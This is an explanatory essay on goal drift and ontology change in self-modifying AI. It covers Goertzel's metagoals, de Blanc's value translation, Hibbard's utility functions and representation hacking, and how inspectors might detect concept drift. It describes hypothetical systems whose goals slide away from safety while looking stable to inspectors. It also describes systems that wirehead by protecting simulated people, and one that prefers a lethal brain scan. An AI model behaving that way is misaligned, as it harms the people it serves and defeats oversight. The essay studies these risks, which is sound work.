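In a 2008 note, Goertzel treated self-modification as a mapping applied over and over, and represented goals that refer to themselves as "hypersets", which are sets that can contain themselves. He suggested that important human goals "might plausibly be preserved" but did not settle how severe goal drift would be in practice. He also warned readers not to mistake the equations for proofs.

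One reader of the post objected to giving the system a top-level goal of preserving its own goals. The reader argued that a system that already wanted to be helpful would preserve that goal whenever doing so was helpful, and that an extra goal would only divert resources into defending the goal system. The reader made an exception for an AI that was less intelligent than people or badly biased. That is a large exception, since an AGI is likely to need the most protection before it can judge its own revisions well.

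In 2020, Goertzel considered a goal that includes its own improvement. It has three parts: achieve something highly beneficial, such as a world in which all sentient beings experience growth, joy and choice; create an improved goal in the spirit of the present one; and fulfil the improved goal. This produces a series of goals, *G*, *G*₁, *G*₂ and so on. The spirit of each goal requires its successor to keep to that spirit too. Goertzel recognized that small errors could still accumulate until the result was totally different from the starting point.

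He argued that the series could plausibly converge, with later goals growing more alike. An extremely advanced AGI might then be able to revise itself while keeping approximately the same goals. But an AGI with human-like goals would be near the start of the series, where successive goals might differ greatly, and he knew of no reason to think it would avoid radical drift. He called the conclusion amusing and interesting, "if not entirely reassuring".

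He illustrated this with the Koch snowflake. It starts as an equilateral triangle, and each step adds a smaller triangle to the middle third of every side of the shape so far. The first few shapes look quite different, but by the hundredth step the changes are too small to see.

The first step in building the snowflake adds a third of the original triangle's area, and each later step adds 4/9 as much as the one before. The total added is (1/3) ÷ (1 − 4/9) = 0.6, so the snowflake's area approaches a limit 60 percent larger than the triangle's. Its outline, however, gets a third longer at every step and grows without limit. Similarly, whether a series of goals converges could depend on how one measures the difference between them, and a series that does converge may end far from where it began.

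### Metagoals and the contraction theorem

In his 2024 paper, Goertzel proposed giving the system a metagoal that would make its goals converge. The simplest version requires each change to be smaller than the previous one:

*d*(*G*(*t* + *N*), *G*(*t*)) < *c* · *d*(*G*(*t*), *G*(*t* − *N*)), with *c* < 1

Here *G*(*t*) is the system's set of goals at time *t*, *N* is the interval between comparisons, and *d* measures how different two sets of goals are. If *c* is 0.9 and the last change measured 0.05, the next must be smaller than 0.045. The system would spend most of its effort on its ordinary goals and some on following this rule.

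The proposal rests on the contraction mapping theorem. Let *F* be a rule that turns one set of goals into the next. *F* is a contraction if it meets MetaMo's stability condition without the allowance *ε*, that is, if each revision leaves any two sets of goals at most *c* times as far apart as before, with *c* again less than 1. If the space of goals is complete, which roughly means it has no gaps at the points that sequences approach, then a contraction has exactly one fixed point *x*\*, a set of goals that *F* leaves unchanged. Repeated revision converges to *x*\* from any starting goals.

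To find how far the goals can move on the way, add up the steps. If the system starts at *x*₀, the first step has length *d*(*x*₀, *F*(*x*₀)). The second is at most *c* times as long, the third at most *c*² times as long, and so on. Therefore

*d*(*x*₀, *x*\*) ≤ *d*(*x*₀, *F*(*x*₀)) × (1 + *c* + *c*² + …) = *d*(*x*₀, *F*(*x*₀)) / (1 − *c*)

With a first step of 0.05 and *c* = 0.9, the total shift can be as large as 0.5. With *c* = 0.5 the limit would be 0.1, and with *c* = 0.99 it would be 5.

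A system can reach this limit. Let *x* be the share of weight that has moved from "keep people safe" to "find novelty", and suppose that each revision follows the rule *F*(*x*) = 0.9*x* + 0.05. Starting from 0, the share rises to 0.05, 0.095 and 0.1355, and approaches 0.5. After 50 revisions it exceeds 0.49, and the next revision changes it by less than 0.0003. An inspector who compared only the latest two versions would find the goals very stable, although the system had given up nearly half its concern for safety. A system that started with all its weight on novelty would also approach 0.5.

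Goertzel's metagoal also differs from the theorem's condition because it compares successive goals of one system, whereas the theorem requires *F* to bring any two starting points closer together. Two systems with very different goals could both take ever smaller steps and stop close to where they began, still far apart. Goertzel argues that the metagoal would make the whole system behave like a contraction on average, but shrinking steps aren't enough to establish this. He recognizes that a system might have several fixed points instead of one.

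### Friction without a spring

Goertzel doesn't expect the changes in the system's goals to shrink to zero. The environment and the system's own workings would keep disturbing the goals, leaving what he calls a low-amplitude "tremor". He compares the system to a damped oscillator, such as a weight on a spring moving through oil, that receives random kicks.

The comparison makes the metagoal seem more protective than it is. The spring pulls the weight back to a particular position, but the metagoal compares the system's goals only with their recent versions, so it resists change, as friction does, without returning the goals to where they started. Many small changes can therefore move the goals a long way. If each change measures 0.01 and has a random direction, the typical distance from the starting goals after 10,000 changes is about 1. If all the changes go in the same direction, 100 are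 enough to move the goals that far.

Designers could limit the total shift in a system's goals by having it compare them with the original ones, for example by requiring them to stay within 0.1 of the originals. But this would also make any mistakes in the original goals harder to correct. The shrinking-step rule has a similar problem. If the first step is 0.05, the hundredth must be smaller than about 0.0000015, so a system that obeyed the rule strictly could no longer accept a substantial correction.

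Goertzel lists seven ways his argument might fail. For example, the metagoal might have too little influence, or the system might gradually learn to work around it. Rare but extreme events might outweigh the usual stabilizing effect. The measure *d* might also omit something important. If *d* compared only the wording and weights in the goal store, it would register no change when the faster planner stopped the system from consulting people.

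Goertzel also describes more flexible versions, in which the system can revise the metagoal and even the measure. He thinks the case for convergence is stronger if the metagoal stabilizes itself as well as the other goals. A changeable measure seems riskier, because the system might come to count a large change as a small one. He answers that changes to the measure must shrink too, as judged by the measure in use at the time.

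### Letting goals change slowly

Goertzel's other group of metagoals aims at "moderated goal evolution", in which the goals may keep changing but not too quickly. One version sets a maximum change *k* for each interval. This gives people time to notice how the goals are changing, but it doesn't limit the total change. With *k* = 0.01 a month, the goals could change by up to 1.2 in ten years.

| Rule | Greatest total change after 100 revisions | Could the system then accept a correction of 0.1? |
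|---|---|---|
| First change is 0.05, and each later one is less than 0.9 times the last | Just under 0.5 | No |
| Each change is at most 0.01 | 1.0 | Yes, over ten revisions |
| Goals stay within 0.1 of the originals | 0.1 | Only if the result is within 0.1 of the originals |

Another version of the metagoal would require a system with unusually steady goals to make them less steady. The system estimates the most that its goals could plausibly have varied over an interval, and tries to bring this figure closer to a target. Each gap between the figure and the target must be smaller than *c* times the previous gap. Suppose the target is 0.10, the current figure is 0.02 and *c* is 0.9. The gap is 0.08 and the next must be smaller than 0.072, so the figure has to rise above 0.028. Setting a maximum for the figure instead of a target avoids this.

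For AGIs with a great deal of computing power, Goertzel proposes a less incremental method based on Schauder's theorem. The theorem guarantees at least one fixed point for a continuous mapping on a suitable set, but there may be many, and it gives no method for finding one. The system would have to search, perhaps by simulating possible versions of itself. In moderated evolution, the fixed point is a stable pattern of behaviour, including a stable way of managing change. Goertzel writes that the goals themselves "may evolve radically and unpredictably over time".

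He expects that, as a useful side effect, having to search for acceptable modifications will give a system a reason to stay simple enough to predict its own behaviour. This could reduce the forecasting errors that cause accidental drift, though a system that understands itself may still be far too complicated for people to understand.

In practice, Goertzel would combine the two approaches. The system might let its goals evolve slowly when it could do so reliably, and otherwise try to keep them stable. If it kept failing to achieve its goals, it would lean towards changing them, even if they might then change faster. If neither approach seemed compatible with its survival or growth, it could set both aside. These exceptions could remove the protection when people most needed it. During a long epidemic, for example, a system meant to keep people safe might fail for months and take this as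 a reason to adopt an easier goal.

Goertzel says he only sketched the proofs, without "anywhere near full rigor". He called for experiments with existing systems, but the 2026 paper on MetaMo didn't include any. A useful test would start copies of a system with different goals, let each revise itself a few hundred times, and measure how far its goals had moved from the originals and from those of the previous version. The measure would have to work even after the system had replaced the concepts in which it first expressed its goals.

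## When the system's concepts change

The entry "keep people safe" could stay unchanged in a system's goal store for ten years, and the system may still end up pursuing something different. The entry's meaning depends on the system's concepts of people and safety, and learning may have replaced those concepts.

A system's ontology can change without any fault in the system. It doesn't have to rewrite its code, and everything it learns may be correct.

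### Diamonds

In *Diamond maximizer*, Yudkowsky (2015) posed the problem using a goal that seems unambiguous, making as much diamond as possible. In diamond, each carbon atom bonds to four others.

*Ontology identification*, an article on the LessWrong forum, describes hypothetical programmers who know about atoms but not what is inside them. Their AI models each atom as a basic object with a type number (6 for carbon) and a list of the atoms bonded to it. The goal is a formula that counts the type-6 objects with exactly four other type-6 objects on their lists. The formula does what the programmers intended as long as the AI models matter this way.

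Then the AI learns about nuclei and adopts a model built from protons, neutrons and electrons. This model contains no type-6 objects, so the formula returns zero whatever the AI does, whether it produces diamonds or soot.

The article also describes a stranger failure, in an AI that can consider only theories built from basic atoms. The simplest such theory that fits the new experiments is that an enormous computer made of basic atoms is simulating nuclear physics and sending the results to the AI's camera. The AI would then try to make diamonds in the world outside this imaginary computer, and it isn't obvious what that would lead it to do in the real world.

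Common sense suggests that carbon atoms were nuclei with six protons all along, and that the AI should count those instead. The article calls this step "utility rebinding" and says nobody has proposed a general formula for it. Rebinding can require a judgment even for diamonds. Carbon-14 forms the same bonds as ordinary carbon but has two extra neutrons. The old goal doesn't determine whether a carbon-14 diamond counts, because the programmers had no concept of a neutron when they wrote it.

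A real system would probably face the problem long before it made any discoveries in physics. As the article points out, it might find a more efficient way to represent diamonds, and a formula written for the old representation would stop working.

### People

The article's example of a harder concept is "person". Chimpanzees have brains built much like ours and some capacity for planning and empathy, but they have smaller frontal cortexes and no recursive language. Someone who redefines "person" in terms of parts of the brain and mental abilities also decides, perhaps without meaning to, whether chimpanzees count as persons.

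Simulated minds would raise the same difficulty. Suppose a system forms its concept of a person when everyone it meets has a human body. Later, someone builds a computer simulation of a human brain that holds conversations, remembers a childhood and asks people not to switch it off. The system could revise its concept to require a living body or to require only the right pattern of thought, since both versions fit everyone it had met before. If the concept requires a living body, the goal "keep people safe" gives the system no reason to object when someone deletes the simulation. If it requires only the right pattern of thought, the goal protects the simulation but may also protect every copy. The system might then conclude that the easiest way to have many safe people is to run a million copies on secure computers.

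Concepts can also merge, which usually does less damage than a split, because a split forces somebody to choose which part of the old concept a goal refers to. *Dialectics for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gives the example of Greek astronomers, who had separate names for the morning star and the evening star before they recognized both as one object, now called Venus. Someone whose goal was to observe the morning star could carry on as before.

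*The Specification Trap* (2025) gives the example of "transparency", which can mean explaining something clearly or reporting it faithfully. An AI that produces clear but false explanations is transparent only in the first sense. The paper argues that retraining on new human preferences won't solve such problems, because people express their preferences in the old vocabulary. That is a real danger until people notice that the two meanings differ and can state which one they want.

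### De Blanc's translation

In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011), Peter de Blanc, then at the Singularity Institute, proposed a way to carry a goal from one model of the world to another. He considered an agent that has to keep part of a room at a certain temperature. The agent first understands temperature as the movement of atoms, as in classical physics, but then adopts a quantum model in which atoms aren't basic, so its goal has to be carried over to the new model. Designers could avoid this problem by defining the goal in terms of what the agent senses, since its possible inputs stay the same when its theories change. De Blanc rejected this because designers care about the world, and the agent might manipulate its inputs instead.

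His models have a finite number of hidden states. At each step the agent acts, the model moves to a state with some probability, and that state produces an observation, again with some probability. The agent has values for the states of its old model and needs values for the states of the new one. De Blanc looks for a mapping φ that turns each new state into a probability distribution over old states. The value of a new state *s* is then

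*U*₁(*s*) = Σ φ(*r* | *s*) × *U*₀(*r*)

where the sum covers every old state *r*, φ(*r* | *s*) is the share of *s* that maps to *r*, and *U*₀(*r*) is the old value of *r*.

De Blanc chooses φ by requiring each model to be able to simulate the other. The agent can translate a new state into old terms, use the old model to predict the effect of an action, and translate the result back with a second mapping. The answer should be close to the new model's direct prediction. The same should hold in the other direction, and the two models should also predict similar observations. He measures each mismatch with Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how poorly one probability distribution approximates another, and searches for the pair of mappings with the smallest total mismatch.

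De Blanc tested the method on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four places and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then learns that the corridor has five places. The best result from ten runs of the search matched the new ends with the old ends and divided the new middle place about equally between two old places. The last two columns show the resulting values for de Blanc's goal and for a different goal, standing in the old third place.

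| Place in the new corridor | Old place it maps to | Value if the goal was the right-hand end | Value if the goal was the old third place |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about half each | 0 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

For de Blanc's goal, the agent goes to the right-hand end, as most people would expect. The other goal is more troublesome because the old third place was both one step from the right-hand end and two steps from the left-hand end. In the longer corridor, the fourth place is one step from the right-hand end and the third is two steps from the left-hand end. The method chooses the fourth, even if the designers were thinking of the distance from the left.

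By de Blanc's own figures, translating a state into the other model and back nearly recovers the two end states but recovers the new middle state only about 28 percent of the time. His observation that the round trip nearly recovers a state therefore holds only for the ends.

The same arithmetic applies to people. Suppose the old model has two states, "person is well", worth 1, and "person is not well", worth 0. The new model also has a state in which the person's body has died but a simulation of their brain is running. If φ maps half of this state to each old one, its value is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5. The designers might have wanted 1 or 0, or might have wanted the system to stop and ask them.

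The system would act on this figure. If a treatment cures a patient 45 percent of the time and otherwise leaves them unwell, it is worth 0.45. A brain scan that kills the patient and reliably starts a simulation is worth 0.5, so the system would choose the scan.

The mapping depends only on how the two models behave, so the 0.5 doesn't express moral uncertainty. De Blanc deliberately made the names of the states irrelevant. A simulation that gave the same answers as a healthy person might map almost entirely to "well", whether or not it felt anything.

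De Blanc calls his method ad hoc and says it would take too much computation for large models. It also assumes that the agent's sensors and possible actions stay the same, which is unlikely for an AGI that improves itself. He leaves open how to handle continuous models and steps of different lengths. He also asks how an agent with values for only some states of a model could extend them to the rest, as a system would have to do when it first encountered a simulated person. He suggests studying how people reinterpret their own values when their picture of the world changes.

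### Describing the goal and finding it again

A goal could instead be a description that the system matches to whatever model it has learned. *Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2011) gives the example of a utility function that is 1 when John Smith is healthy and 0 otherwise. Designers might describe him by his name, address and photographs. The agent learns a model of the world, finds the part of it that fits the description, and calculates utility from the state of that part.

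Hibbard mainly wanted to prevent a kind of wireheading in which an agent falsifies its own observations. In one of his examples, an agent earns 1 whenever its last action matches a variable in its environment that it can observe directly. It can predict the variable on three steps out of four and must guess on the fourth, so it averages (3 + 0.5) / 4 = 0.875. If it fed itself false observations, it would lose track of the variable and average only 0.5, so it has no reason to falsify them. This works because the goal refers to the variable in the agent's model instead of the observation. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) argues that basing utility functions on states does not guarantee this protection, since some of these functions directly reward self-delusion.

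The approach also suits ontology change, because the agent can match the description again whenever its model changes. Hibbard expected these matches to change as an agent learned, and in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) he recommended recalculating the utility function along with the model. But he assumed that someone would supply the matching algorithm. He also warned that a description might match nothing, in which case the agent would fail or keep looking. A description might also match too much, since the photographs of John Smith would also fit a simulation with his name, face and memories.

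Hibbard proves, under some assumptions, that an agent won't choose to modify its utility function. This resembles Omohundro's argument that systems will protect their goals, but the proof doesn't protect the agent's concepts from change. Hibbard explains that an agent can't use its present model to judge in advance whether a more accurate one would be better, so it has to learn the better model from what has already happened. Gandhi could refuse the pill because he foresaw what it would make him do, but an agent of this kind adopts a new concept of health because the concept fits the evidence, without checking how the change will affect its goal.

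### Representation drift and representation hacking

*Goal Changes in Intelligent Agents* (Herd, Read and colleagues, 2018) separates changes in what an agent wants from changes in how it interprets the world. It calls the second kind representation drift. For example, someone who decides that cows count as pets may start protecting cows, even though their attitude to pets hasn't changed.

Their analysis leads to a dilemma. Designers can stop an agent from acquiring new goals by hard-wiring the ones it has, but those goals then depend entirely on a few definitions that learning may undermine. Alternatively, they can let value spread by association, as it does in people. Herd and colleagues give the example of a Christian who first helped the poor to obey God, came to value helping them in its own right, and still wants to help after losing their faith. Wang called this process goal alienation.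 It looked like a fault in the system that kept clearing corridors, but here it preserves a good aim after the belief behind it has gone.

Association may lead the agent to acquire aims nobody wanted, and it makes the agent more vulnerable to representation hacking. In this form of wireheading, an agent deliberately changes its representations so that its goals seem to be fulfilled. An agent that values fluffy bunnies might simulate them rather than look after real ones. A system told to keep people safe might protect simulated people instead, because that is much easier.

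To protect against hacking, Herd and colleagues would define goals carefully so that simulations can't fulfil them. That seems right for goals about bunnies, but for goals about people it would settle a moral question in advance by assuming that no simulated mind is ever a person.

CogPrime falls between the two options. It has explicit top-level goals, but Goertzel and Pitt wanted to surround them with related concepts. This should make the system less dependent on any one definition, but it would also create more ways for the system's interpretation of a goal to shift as those concepts change.

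### The spirit of a goal

Another reply, from Goertzel and Pitt, is to give the system a top-level goal of understanding its other top-level goals better. When such a system first met a simulated mind, it would have a reason to notice that "keep people safe" had become unclear and to investigate.

This is better than applying whichever concept predicts best. But the system would still need a standard for what counts as better understanding, and the goal of understanding is also written in concepts that may change. The system could learn everything about how bodies avoid injury and conclude that safety is the absence of tissue damage. That definition would be more precise than the original concept, but people kept in comfortable cells would meet it.

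In *Chinese Parent Theorem*, Goertzel suspects that the "really hard problem" of making a predictably beneficial AGI is creating a Goal Evaluator that updates the goal correctly as the world and the system's knowledge change, while keeping the "spirit" of the original. He adds that this spirit is very subjective. Even a proof that GOLEM keeps its Evaluator would therefore not solve this problem.

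He suggests leaving this to human judgment, combined through CAV, a method for finding a compact and consistent set of values close to those of humanity as a whole. Goertzel and Pitt illustrate it with Bob Jones, who often longs to kill all Martians but aspires to be nonviolent. Both CAV and Yudkowsky's CEV would leave out the killing, CEV because of what Bob aspires to and CAV because few people share the wish and it doesn't fit the overall pattern of human values. They later preferred the name Coherent Blended Volition, since people had taken CAV to mean an average.

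The difference between averaging and blending views matters for simulated minds. If 60 percent of people considered a simulation a person, an average would give it a value of 0.6, much like de Blanc's 0.5. A blend might instead protect simulations from deletion without giving the system credit for making copies. Goertzel and Pitt require the people involved to agree, to some extent, that the blend includes enough of what is essential to their own views. Reaching that agreement could take a long time, and the process works only if people understand the question.

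It also assumes that the system can find the people whose judgment it needs. *Ontology identification* considers an AI meant to ask its programmers when it is unsure how to reinterpret a goal. If the AI defines programmers as things made of carbon atoms and its new model contains only quantum fields, it may no longer know whom to ask. Herd and colleagues also doubt that an instruction to check with people is much easier to interpret than the goals it is meant to clarify.

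Goertzel also expected that interacting with the AGI would change people's values, including those of its judges. He therefore did not expect the system to stay consistent with "legacy human" goals forever. He thought humans and AGI would develop together in some unpredicted direction, which he found interesting rather than alarming. But if the AGI's goals and people's values changed together, human approval could not show whether the spirit of the original goal had survived.

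### Translating between models

*Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) makes parts of the translation problem more precise by asking when a concept in one agent's model is sure to have a counterpart in another's. Its two agents, Alice and Bob, make the same predictions about two parts of the world but may explain them with different hidden variables, or "latents". Each agent's latent has to account for everything that connects the two parts, so once Alice knows the value of hers, she learns nothing more about one part by observing the other.

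They prove that Alice can guarantee that Bob's latent determines hers, whatever latent he uses, if and only if each of the two parts of the world is enough by itself to determine hers. If each part is enough, the two parts share the information that determines her latent, and Bob's latent has to include everything the parts share. Conversely, Bob can use either part alone as his latent, so Alice has no guarantee unless each part determines hers.

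Temperature meets the condition approximately. In a gas at equilibrium, measuring either of two well-separated regions reveals the temperature, and once the temperature is known, the details of one region give almost no further information about the other. The theorem allows for such approximations. De Blanc's agent should therefore be able to keep its goal about temperature when it moves to a quantum model, if both models make the same predictions about the gas.

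Diamond may qualify too, since either half of a stone reveals its structure. It is much harder to think of two parts of the world that would each reveal whether a person is safe. The theorem guarantees only that a translation exists, and Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that the agents still have to find it. The theorem also applies only where the models agree. If the old model makes no predictions about simulated minds, the theorem can't show how to extend the old concept of a person to them.

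Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, study a person who rates an AI's behaviour. They assume the rating depends on features the person cares about, each weighted by how much the person likes it. Another model can represent the person's values if a linear translation turns its features into the person's and fits the person's beliefs about what they observe. In an invented example, if "safe" translates as 0.7 × "uninjured" + 0.3 × "free to leave" and the person gives safety a weight of 10, the other model should give its two features weights of 7 and 3. This is de Blanc's method in a new setting, since it translates the new description into the old one and then applies the old values. Lang and Forré note that nobody has an explicit list of the features people use. They suggest building the other model from large trained networks but leave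 the experiments to future work.

*The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) treats the meaning of a goal as the behaviour that would best achieve it. A change in how a system represents its goals or the world preserves this meaning if the best behaviour stays the same. For instance, a driver can leave bike paths out of a mental map without changing the best route, because cars can't use them. Inspectors could use this standard to discard harmless revisions, but not to work out which of the remaining ones are mistakes, because designers would want some changes in behaviour. For example, a system that learns there is a person inside a sealed container ought to stop treating it as cargo.

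### Checking what the words pick out

One clear use of a readable goal store here is to show inspectors which concepts to check. If a stored goal is "keep people safe", they know that a change in the system's concept of a person matters more than a change in its concept of a teapot.

The words can also give false reassurance. *Alignment Games* (2026), a framework for people and AI systems that work together, warns that shared language may hide differences in how they understand a concept. An engineer who reads "people" will assume it has its human meaning.

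Inspectors could use examples to test whether the system's concept of a person has changed. They might keep a list of 500 cases, including a sleeping child, a patient in a coma, a chimpanzee and a simulated brain, and have the system classify them before and after each major change to its concepts. If 12 answers changed, inspectors could examine those 12 cases instead of reading thousands of revised links. This would show if the system had stopped counting patients in comas as people, but it would miss changes to any kind of case that nobody had thought to include.

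Other tools might show when the human list is incomplete. In *Concept frustration*, Parisini, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026) compare the concepts people give a model with those that large networks learn for themselves, and look for contradictions that arise because the human set is missing a concept. Their measures, which account for the model's task, detected such contradictions where ordinary distance comparisons failed. Inspectors could learn from such a warning that they need a new category, but not how much to value the things in it.

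People may be able to learn some of the new categories. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (2025) describes how researchers extracted unfamiliar chess concepts from AlphaZero, which plays better than any human, and taught them to four top grandmasters. A grandmaster can test a new chess concept by seeing whether it helps to win games, but inspectors who learned a system's new concept of a person would have no comparable way to test whether it was the right one.
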